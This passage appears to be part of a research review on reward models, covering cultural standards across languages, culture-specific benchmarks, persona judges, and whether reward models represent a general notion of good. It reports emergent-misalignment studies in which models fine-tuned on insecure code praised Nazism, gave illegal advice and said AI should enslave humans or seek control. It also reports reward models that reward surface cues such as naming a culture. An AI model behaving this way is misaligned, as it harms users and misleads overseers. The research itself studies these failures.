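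Languages with less text on the web tended to get higher scores, with a rank correlation of −0.81 for the reward models. Zhou and colleagues suspect that models score more generously when they are unsure what good text looks like. Language still predicted the score after they controlled for uncertainty, so uncertainty explains only part of the effect. A difference in standard can't explain the shift, since the content was the same. Developers could set a threshold for each language, but they would then depend on language-identification software. In one test, such software labelled 44% of mixed Hindi-English prompts as English.

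### Why translated benchmarks cannot detect a change of standard

A benchmark made by translation keeps the English verdicts. Scoring models against those verdicts assumes that there is no concept shift, so a model loses points for responding to one. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 translated pairs, and local raters would reverse the verdict on 50 of them. A model that has learned the local standard perfectly would score 95%, while one that applies the English standard everywhere would score 100%.

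Filtering prompts can make this problem harder to see. Gureja and colleagues removed prompts about English-specific concepts that might not exist in other languages or might be hard to translate. This made the comparison between languages fairer but probably removed some of the prompts on which standards were most likely to differ.

Harm classifiers have the same weakness when developers train them on translated English data. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-Guard*, say that such data often miss regional nuances. Their own classifiers, trained on examples generated for Southeast Asian settings, detected regionally sensitive content better. *TWGuard* (2026), which adapts a classifier to Taiwan, also warns that a classifier that supports a language may not be reliable everywhere people use that language.

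Using judgments from people who use the language avoids this assumption. Liu and colleagues also tested their judges against human ratings of responses in 47 language varieties. GPT-6.1 matched the human preference 72.0% of the time, and the other two judges matched it about 75% of the time. A judge can therefore be almost perfectly consistent across translations and still disagree with people on about a quarter of pairs. The disagreements could come from different standards, misread responses, or ratings that other people would not share.

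### Choosing the culturally correct answer

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, CARB, in which the correct answer depends on the culture. It has 8,576 questions about ten cultures, covering everyday knowledge, values, safety and language. The reward model has to pick the right response out of four, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The researchers had strong language models write the right responses from reference material about the culture in question, and the wrong ones from material that did not match it. Three annotators checked 200 questions per culture, with over 80% agreement.

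The best model, Qwen3-235B, averaged 76.5%, and the best ordinary reward model averaged 73.0%. Models did best on safety and worst on values, which were tested with questions from the World Values Survey. CARB was more useful than M-RewardBench for choosing a reward model. When the researchers trained a chatbot with each of 17 reward models, CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in the chatbots' results on cultural tests, while M-RewardBench scores explained less than 10%.

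To see what the scores depended on, Zhang and colleagues altered responses to 300 questions about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish-speaking cultures. Suppose a response says that Chinese families give children money in red envelopes at New Year. The researchers' four alterations would work like this:

- **Changing the concept.** "Red" becomes "white", a colour for funerals, and the word "Chinese" stays. The response is now wrong.
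- **Removing the culture's name.** "Chinese families" becomes "families".
- **Translating.** The response is in another language but makes the same claim.
- **Rephrasing.** The wording changes and the claim does not.

A reward model that judges the custom should lower its score sharply when the custom changes and only slightly when the wording, language or label does. Three of the ten models behaved this way, and they were among the best performers on the benchmark. The scores of the other seven moved less when the custom changed than when the wording, language or label did. A chatbot trained with one of these seven could raise its reward by mentioning the culture's name without getting the custom right.

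Some of this sensitivity is reasonable. A reply is less helpful if it isn't in the language the user wrote in, and removing the name of a culture can make a claim unclear. Rephrasing is the cleanest of the three tests because it should make no difference to the reader.

### Small reward models trained on local norms

In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained reward models specifically for cultural appropriateness. They collected about 1,600 norms from existing datasets and had language models write scenes in which a norm matters but nobody states it. After automatic checks, they had 4,192 questions set in 19 cultures. GPT-5.6 Sol, which could see the norm, scored responses from 1 to 5, and the researchers turned these scores into preference pairs.

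The researchers then used each reward model to choose the best of 16 responses to each new question. The table gives the average quality of the chosen responses on NormCompass, the researchers' own test, and on CultureForest, an earlier benchmark by a team with some of the same members.

| Reward model | Parameters | NormCompass | CultureForest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | – | 3.60 | 56.93 |
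| CRISP | 0.6 billion | 3.87 | 58.89 |
| CRISP | 4 billion | 3.92 | 60.23 |
| Skywork V2 Qwen3 | 4 billion | 3.71 | 55.37 |
| QRM Gemma-2 | 27 billion | 3.80 | 56.23 |
| INF-ORM Llama-3.1 | 70 billion | 3.83 | 55.44 |

Even the smaller CRISP model beat a general reward model more than 100 times its size. On CultureForest, all seven general models tested did worse than random choice, so their rewards went slightly against the local norms.

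Another test suggests that general reward models can mistake politeness for following a cultural norm. For each scene, the researchers wrote one response that followed the norm, one that was plausible but left out the decisive action, and one that politely broke the norm. General models often scored the response that followed the norm above the vague one, but were much less reliable when the alternative was polite and wrong. For the German farewell gift, they favoured thanking everyone warmly and opening the present later in private, whereas CRISP favoured opening it in front of the group, which is the norm there.

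CRISP had an advantage on NormCompass because the model that supplied its training labels also graded the test. That model agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other (0.73 and 0.70), but CRISP may still have learned some of the grader's biases. The CultureForest results are better evidence of transfer, although the differences there are only a few points.

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) tested how well reward models predict which chatbot responses people in seven countries prefer. A general reward model predicted 58.6% of people's choices on average. Training it further on each country's own data raised this to 62.1%, and the researchers' method reached 63.4%. Some of the gain may have come from learning about the kinds of conversation in the dataset rather than about national preferences. Testing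 the model trained on Chilean data on Canadian choices would help to separate these two effects.

Their method concentrates on pairs where a country's raters disagree with the general model, but gives less weight to large disagreements:

weight = min(1, e^((g_chosen − g_rejected)/β))

Here g is the general model's score and β controls how quickly the weight falls. If β is 1 and the general model scores the rejected response 0.5 higher than the chosen one, the pair has a weight of 0.61. If it scores the rejected response 2 higher, the weight is 0.14. Oh and colleagues reason that a large disagreement is more likely to be a rater's error. But if two countries really have opposite standards on a question, the method will give the least weight to the pairs that show this most clearly.

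### Judges with regional personas

Developers who lack raters in a region sometimes tell a language model to judge as someone from there would. Jang, Son and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CuRSE-Bench* with 10,709 descriptions of images that look ordinary in most places but carry an insulting, political or otherwise harmful meaning in one region. They also included 2,648 control descriptions that are recognizably harmful without local knowledge. One language model scored every description once with no persona and six times as an anthropologist of a particular region, with notes on its history and customs.

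On a scale from 0 to 10, the judge with a persona from the relevant region scored the culture-specific descriptions 7.74 on average, compared with 6.92 for the judge without a persona. Their scores on the controls differed by only 0.02, so the personas did not simply make the judge harsher. The judge without a persona scored the disguised scenes quite high partly because the instructions to every judge specified which type of harm to assess.

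The researchers also changed the notes while keeping the persona. The East Asian judge averaged 7.67 with notes on East Asia, 7.45 with none and 7.16 with notes on Europe. The notes therefore had an effect beyond that of the instruction to think like a local expert.

These results are about language models and give little direct evidence about people. Native speakers confirmed that the descriptions were harmful in the target region, but the scores came from personas. The six regions are very broad and leave out Africa, Central Asia and Oceania, and all the descriptions are in English. Every description was harmful somewhere, so the test could not show how often a persona would condemn one that is harmless everywhere.

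Personas can also change scores for reasons unrelated to culture. When Jang and colleagues rescored an older benchmark, the judge without a persona gave requests for health advice an average harm score of 6.8. With North American, South Asian and East Asian personas, the judge's averages were between 3.2 and 4.1. All three were much lower, so most of the change probably came from using a persona at all.

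*Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared personas with actual people. Five American and five mainland Chinese annotators rated 626 generated images of things like food and clothing. The two groups agreed about which culture each image showed, but their ratings had a correlation of −0.12. The researchers chose many of the questions because they expected disagreement, so this figure does not estimate how far the two countries differ.

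Six models rated the same images and rarely gave low scores. On the 213 images that the Americans rated 2 or below out of 5, the models gave ratings that low 10% to 24% of the time. The most effective American persona raised this only to 22% to 27%. On Chinese images, five of the six models stayed closer to the Chinese ratings than to the American ones, even when told to judge as Americans. Personas moved the scores in the right direction but were poor substitutes for the raters.

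### A different concept or more local facts?

A reward model can learn to recommend opening the gift without learning a new concept of appropriateness. Germans and people who open gifts in private may both want to show the giver respect, and differ only in which act shows it. If so, the rule "do what shows respect here" would cover both groups, provided the model knew the local customs. Learning to use *bu daode* would take more than learning local customs, because the term groups wrong acts differently from "immoral".

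Jang and colleagues' experiment with the notes supports the simpler account, because changing the facts in the input changed the verdicts without any new training. Models also do fairly well when someone has written the norm down. In *The Culture Within* (2026), human annotators agreed with two model judges about 86% of the time on whether a response followed a documented norm.

But missing facts probably do not explain all of CRISP's advantage. A language model with 70 billion parameters has probably learned more about German customs than one with 0.6 billion. The larger reward model may have encoded the custom but given it too little weight compared with warmth and politeness. If so, cultural training changed the standard that the model applied, and its concept and stored facts did not have to change much. Alternatively, the small models may have memorised norms that reappeared in the test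 scenes.

Researchers could distinguish these explanations by adding the relevant norm to a general reward model's input. If the model then chose as well as CRISP, it had either not learned the norm or failed to recall it. If it still preferred the polite mistake, it was applying a different standard.

Some local knowledge is hard to write as a list of norms. *JuICE* (2026) examines cultural errors in long chatbot answers, which 44 native speakers in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh helped to find. One answer used the scent of jasmine to make an Indonesian city seem pleasant, though many Indonesians associate it with funerals. *JuICE* calls errors of connotation, fit or missing context "thick", partly after the philosophers' thick concepts. Thick errors made up 46.5% of the errors that people found, but 24.0% of those GPT-5.1 found and 39.1% of those Gemini 3 Pro found.

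The best model at locating the errors had an F1 score of only 0.51, and none found more than 48% of the errors that people had found. Giving the judges descriptions and examples of each type of thick error improved their results. JuICE shows that a judge needs far more than a list of etiquette rules, and has to notice which association matters in a particular story. It does not show that these judgments are shapeless in McDowell's sense, because the association between jasmine and funerals is a fact that anyone can state.

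### The objection that cultural training stereotypes people

A reward model trained on "what Germans do" may treat every German as typical. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model can reproduce a country's supposed dominant norm while overlooking substantial disagreement within it. It adds that country, language, values and practices are not interchangeable measures of culture. Saakyan and colleagues' finding that cultural zones explain only about 5% of the variation in raters' strictness supports the warning about overlooked disagreement. Yuan and colleagues also caution against using their models to make assumptions about individuals.

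One reply is that many norms describe situations more than personalities. A visitor who asks how to behave at a German farewell party wants to know what the other guests will expect, whatever they privately think of the custom. This defence works when the user has named the setting, but not when a system guesses the culture from a surname or a language and changes its advice on medicine or family life.

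Defenders can also point out that a reward model that leaves culture out still applies a standard. In Yuan and colleagues' test, that standard led the general reward models to recommend the wrong behaviour at the party. This is a good reason to correct the standard, but it does not justify replacing a single uniform answer with a uniform answer for each country.

Training can also turn a modest majority's preference into a rule for everyone. If 60% of people in a country prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B, a system that always picks the highest-scoring answer gives everyone A. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes a similar problem when developers combine judgments into a single winner. In its example, "1957" and "1963" are both acceptable answers under different interpretations of a question, but only "1957" becomes the training target.

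Developers can reduce this loss by keeping the groups' judgments separate. Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's agreement with each group of raters instead of a combined average. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for African languages, favours policies that give regions some say in what counts as acceptable. People within a region also disagree, so those who write a local policy still have to decide whose view prevails. To detect a 60/40 split, developers would need several people from the same place to judge each item. In CRISP's data, each scene instead has one norm that determines the right answer.

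## Whether reward models contain a general notion of good

When a general reward model favours opening a German farewell gift in private, it is scoring a situation that its training pairs probably never covered. The score might come from a general notion of good that the model applies to every topic, or from a collection of separate tendencies, such as scoring warmth highly.

### What would count as a general notion

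Researchers look for a general notion of good in the reward model's hidden representation, the list of numbers h that it computes from a text. A direction in this representation is a list of weights w of the same length, and the inner product ⟨w, h⟩ measures how far the text lies along it. Researchers test whether a direction affects the model's behaviour by steering, which means adding a multiple of w to h and seeing what changes.

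Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, define an evaluative representation as one that encodes how favourable something is to the model in its current context. Representing an ice cream as good is evaluative, while representing it as cold is descriptive. They set three tests for whether a direction is evaluative. It should predict the model's preferences across tasks and contexts, its reading should change when the model's evaluation of the same task changes, and steering along it should change the model's choices.

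Every ordinary reward model has a direction that predicts and controls its scores, because the score is ⟨u, h⟩ and u is a direction. This is true even of a model that scores only length. To have a general notion of good, a model must also represent some feature that separates good from bad across very different topics, such as kicks and taunts, and its score must depend on that feature.

### Scoring every one-word answer

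In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten leading reward models to score answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They tested every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer, about 256,000 tokens for models built from Google's Gemma 2 and 128,000 for those built from Meta's Llama 3.

The rankings were positively correlated but differed greatly, even between two models from the same developer. One, built from Gemma, gave its highest scores to words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope", and its lowest mostly to slurs and words for violence. The other, built from Llama, gave its highest score to "freedom" and its lowest mostly to fragments of computer code. Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. The researchers suspect that these words often appear in the rejected,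 unsafe responses of the training data. If so, the low scores come from the contexts in which the words appeared rather than from the groups they refer to.

The researchers then replaced "greatest" with "best" and with "worst". Negative words generally scored higher when the question asked for the worst thing than when it asked for the best, but many tokens scored badly on both questions, and a few, including "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both. These scores don't fit a model that scores only how good the named thing is, which would rank the words the same way for all three questions. They also don't fit a model that treats "worst" as the exact opposite of "best", which would reverse its ranking between those two questions.

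This result fits Geach's account of "good". The models score how good an answer is, and a good answer to a question about the worst thing names something bad. A model has to separate good things from bad ones to some extent to reverse its scores for negative words, so the reversal is modest evidence of a general distinction.

Even after the researchers controlled for the emotional tone of words, more common words scored higher in eight of the ten models on the "worst" question, though in only two on the "best" question. One-word answers are unlike the responses that reward models usually receive, but the researchers found similar patterns in somewhat longer answers.

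### Values inherited from the base model

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) followed up on the contrast between "love" and "freedom" using lists of words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success" and "ability", or with communion, such as "family" and "friendship". Across 27 positively worded questions, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based ones did. Negatively worded questions reversed the pattern. The same difference appeared in the word probabilities of the underlying language models, even before any training to follow instructions.

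The researchers trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma model, using identical preference pairs and settings to rule out differences in the data. With 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two narrowed early in training but never closed. On a second dataset, they varied the number of pairs from 13,000 to 106,000, and the gap largely disappeared only at roughly 100,000. Reward models built from a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs.

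Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed by a large margin after training on more than 630,000 pairs. That team had added a penalty that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which might also preserve its values. Le and colleagues' anchoring has a related purpose, so a method that helps a reward model transfer could also keep more of the base model's biases. Nobody has isolated this effect in these experiments.

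Preference pairs rarely require a choice between love and freedom, so they leave the relative weight of the two largely open, and the base model determines it instead. This suggests that a reward model has broad evaluative tendencies before it is trained on any rater's labels, but that these tendencies vary between model families. The families differ mostly in which values they prioritize. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

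### Concept directions in two reward models

A more direct approach is to look for "helpfulness" inside a reward model. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) compared the representations of contrasting texts to find a direction for each of six concepts. The cosine in the table measures how closely each concept's direction matches the scoring weights u (1 means the same direction, 0 means no alignment). The slope is how much the score changes when one unit of the concept's direction is added to the representation.

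| Concept | Skywork: cosine | Skywork: slope | ArmoRM: cosine | ArmoRM: slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 0.074 | 0.0034 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | −0.052 | −0.0032 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 0.080 | 0.0079 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 0.047 | 0.0040 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 0.062 | 0.0063 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 0.080 | 0.0063 |

Nadaf reports that Skywork's score rises in a nearly straight line as helpfulness is added, whereas ArmoRM's reward does not align cleanly with any single concept. The ArmoRM finding is weaker than it looks because ArmoRM's scores are on a much smaller scale. On helpfulness pairs, the average difference between the two responses was 6.4 points for Skywork and 0.08 for ArmoRM. Adding one unit of the helpfulness direction shifts the score by about 13% of that average difference in Skywork and 10% in ArmoRM. ArmoRM's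 small slope therefore does not show that the model represents helpfulness non-linearly.

ArmoRM's cosine is much lower, and the scale of its scores can't explain this because cosines don't depend on scale. But ArmoRM scores 19 separate objectives and weights them according to the prompt, while the measurement used a plain average of the 19 directions. A model that weights helpfulness heavily for some prompts and lightly for others could have a low cosine on this measure.

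The straight line in Skywork is also weak evidence about how the model represents helpfulness. If the direction is added just before the final step, the formula ⟨u, h⟩ guarantees a straight line for any concept. Skywork's slopes are all about 2.9 times its cosines, which is what the formula would produce. Confidence and hedging are close to opposites, yet both raise the score, so the six directions may share some other feature of the example texts, such as length.

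Nadaf's comparison of helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity is better evidence that reward models represent something general. The cosines between the directions for these four qualities ranged from 0.53 to 0.92 in Skywork and from 0.34 to 0.95 in ArmoRM, so the directions partly overlap in each model. The overlap may represent something other than goodness, since verbosity is one of the four qualities.

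### Bad code and unrelated bad conduct

Reward models start from language models, so experiments on language models provide some evidence here. In *Nature*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no comment about it. The trained model then gave malicious answers to harmless questions unrelated to code. It praised Nazi ideology, gave illegal advice and wrote that AI should enslave humans. Such answers made up 20% of its responses to a selected set of questions, compared with none from the original model, and the rate rose to about 50% for GPT-4.1. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. Training on secure code did not produce it.

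A flawed function and praise for a dictator have little in common on the surface. If a model kept separate rules for code and politics, training it on one should not affect the other. The effect's spread from code to politics suggests that the model represents both flawed code and praise for a dictator as bad, a grouping that McDowell's outsider could not make, and that training shifted its behaviour along a broad dimension of good and bad.

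The effect can occur without written examples of bad conduct. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3-mini by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers. The model received only a number for each answer, yet its misconduct also spread. The researchers suggest that such a sparse signal is enough because it draws on a representation the model already has.

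Training on the same insecure code did not produce similar misalignment when Betley and colleagues had the user ask for it, for instance for educational purposes. The researchers therefore think that the assistant's perceived intent matters, not only the content of its messages. Giving flawed code to a teacher who needs an example is helpful, but giving it to a customer who wants a working website is a betrayal. A broad good–bad dimension could also explain this result, but only if it represents the act in its context instead of the code alone.

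Developers have turned this finding into a technique called inoculation prompting, in which they train the model with a prompt that requests or explains the unwanted behaviour, then remove the prompt after training. In one experiment in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), such a prompt cut misaligned answers from 11% to 2%, but the rate rose to 13% with some prompts at test time. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applies the idea at an earlier stage of training and reports that misalignment outside the training domain fell from 41% to 17%. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the behaviour returns most strongly with prompts that the model represents as similar to the inoculation context. Inoculation seems to tie the bad behaviour to a context rather than remove it.

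The protective effect of reframing does not appear in every model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) repeated the comparison with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Between 1.8% and 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, and between 4.5% and 8.0% after training on the educational version. However, a finer measurement at the first training step showed that insecure code pushed the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers than the educational version did.

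### Bad acts or bad characters

Perhaps the model has learned what kind of character is speaking instead of a general notion of bad acts. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a hidden representation into many features, only a few of which are active for any given text. They looked for features that became more active after training on bad advice. Steering GPT-4o towards one of these, which they call a "toxic persona", made it misaligned, and steering misaligned models away from it suppressed the misconduct. Some models' written reasoning also included references to taking on a "bad boy" persona. This account also explains the effect of reframing, since answering a teacher's request for flawed code gives no sign of a bad character.

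Nadaf's work on the Qwen model supports the persona account. The model processed identical responses after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the speaker as cautious. The resulting internal differences had much in common across four subjects, including medicine and code. When Nadaf removed these shared directions throughout training on bad advice, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. However, removing the directions also prevented the model from learning to give the bad advice, so the experiment did not separate broad misalignment from the narrow behavior the model was trained on.

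The persona account still involves some evaluation, because a model that groups a reckless doctor, a saboteur and an admirer of dictators as one type of character must represent something that these people share. But representing how a bad character talks is different from ranking two answers by quality.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject both a universal misalignment direction and a general evil persona. They used the original model's representation to measure how close 822 user prompts were to the training examples. The trained model gave worse answers to closer prompts, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and "evilness". Changing only the format of the training data, for example by rewriting medical advice as code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. Telling a model to be evil did not produce the same consistent relationship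 with distance.

In one model, training on bad medical advice and training on bad financial advice produced similar misalignment directions (cosine 0.77), but the directions from bad medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated (cosine −0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%. If both kinds of training had acted through a single good–bad direction, the rate should have fallen. In another model, a dataset of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, produced a direction similar to the one from bad medical advice (cosine 0.80). A direction shared by different datasets may therefore represent answers that people dislike, or a conversational format, rather than moral wrongness.

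The kind of misconduct also varies with the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that training on insecure code tends to make models seek control and violate privacy, while training on incorrect advice leads them to make harmful recommendations. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found emergent misalignment consistently in only two of 12 open models. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) adds that superficial properties of the training data, such as response length, can determine how easily misalignment appears to reverse. Emergent misalignment is good evidence that some models connect very different kinds of bad conduct, but weak evidence that they do so along one dimension.

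### Good, true and favoured

In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) looked for an evaluative dimension without training a model to misbehave. They had a Qwen model support or oppose 175 statements about values, and took the direction along which its representations varied most. Steering along this direction also changed whether the model classified news headlines as positive or negative. Positions along it correlated at 0.995 with positions along a direction that separates true from false claims about alphabetical order.

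That correlation suggests a dimension for assent as much as one for goodness. "Yes, I support this" and "yes, a comes before b" both express approval, but the second has nothing to do with value. The distinction matters for reward models because a user may want an assistant to agree with a false claim. In Nadaf's measurements, agreement was the concept most closely aligned with Skywork's score.

Gilg and colleagues found a direction that passes all three of their tests in Gemma 3. They had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 choose between pairs of tasks, estimated a value for each task from the choices, and fitted a direction to predict these values. On topics left out of the fitting, the predictions correlated with the values at 0.83 for Gemma and 0.87 for Qwen. Adding the direction to one task's representation and subtracting it from the other's moved Gemma's rate of choosing the first task from about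 1% to 99%. Steering had no comparable effect on Qwen.

In Gemma, the direction normally placed harmful tasks 4.52 points below harmless ones. When Gemma was instructed to act as an evil persona, the direction placed them 1.15 points above. The direction therefore tracks what the current persona favours, much like "good" in Hare's story of the missionary. This could help a reward model if the direction adapted to a hospital's standards, but a direction that tracked good answers in one role might also track bad ones in another.

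Models may also represent morality along several dimensions. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) compares how 23 models represent virtues and their opposing vices. Positive values indicate overlap and negative values indicate separation. Sanctity and degradation were clearly separate (−0.75 on average), but care and harm overlapped (0.31). A single strong good–bad dimension should have separated both pairs. However, *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) identifies a direction in three models that encodes whether a moral judgment is positive or negative, independent of whether its reasoning concerns rules or consequences. These results are compatible if models represent general approval alongside more specific moral distinctions.

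### When the score uses something else

Even if a reward model represented goodness perfectly, its score could depend mainly on something else. For example, the model might represent how good a response is with one number and how polite it is with another, then weight goodness by 0.2 and politeness by 0.8 when computing the score.

| Response | Goodness | Politeness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the local custom | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |
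| Breaks it politely | 1 | 3 | 2.6 |

The worse response scores higher, although anyone who inspected the representation could tell which was better. The direction would also pass a steering test, because adding goodness to a response would raise its score. If good responses in the training pairs were usually polite as well, training on those pairs would do little to change the weights. Clymer and colleagues' reward models made errors of this kind when they favoured forbidden answers.

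Refusals may also depend on only part of what a model represents, as *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) argues in its title. In reward models, Nadaf found that the components that seemed to contribute most to a score were often not the ones that changed it most when altered. That comparison used only one preference pair for each quality, but it is a reason to test a feature's effect instead of inferring it from a cosine. Sparse autoencoders can help find features to test. *SAFER* (2025) uses one to identify safety-related features in an existing reward model, and *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds one into the model so that developers can trace each score to a small number of features.

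The insecure-code experiments trained models that write text, so they do not show how a reward model's scores would change. A direct test would be to train a reward model to prefer insecure code to secure code, then have it score answers about medicine, politics and friendship. If its scores for cruel or dishonest answers rose, the scores would depend on a broad evaluative feature. Repeating the training with prompts in which a teacher asks for flawed code would show whether that feature depends on context. If neither version changed the other scores, the reward model might still represent good and bad in general, but its scores for code would not depend on that representation.
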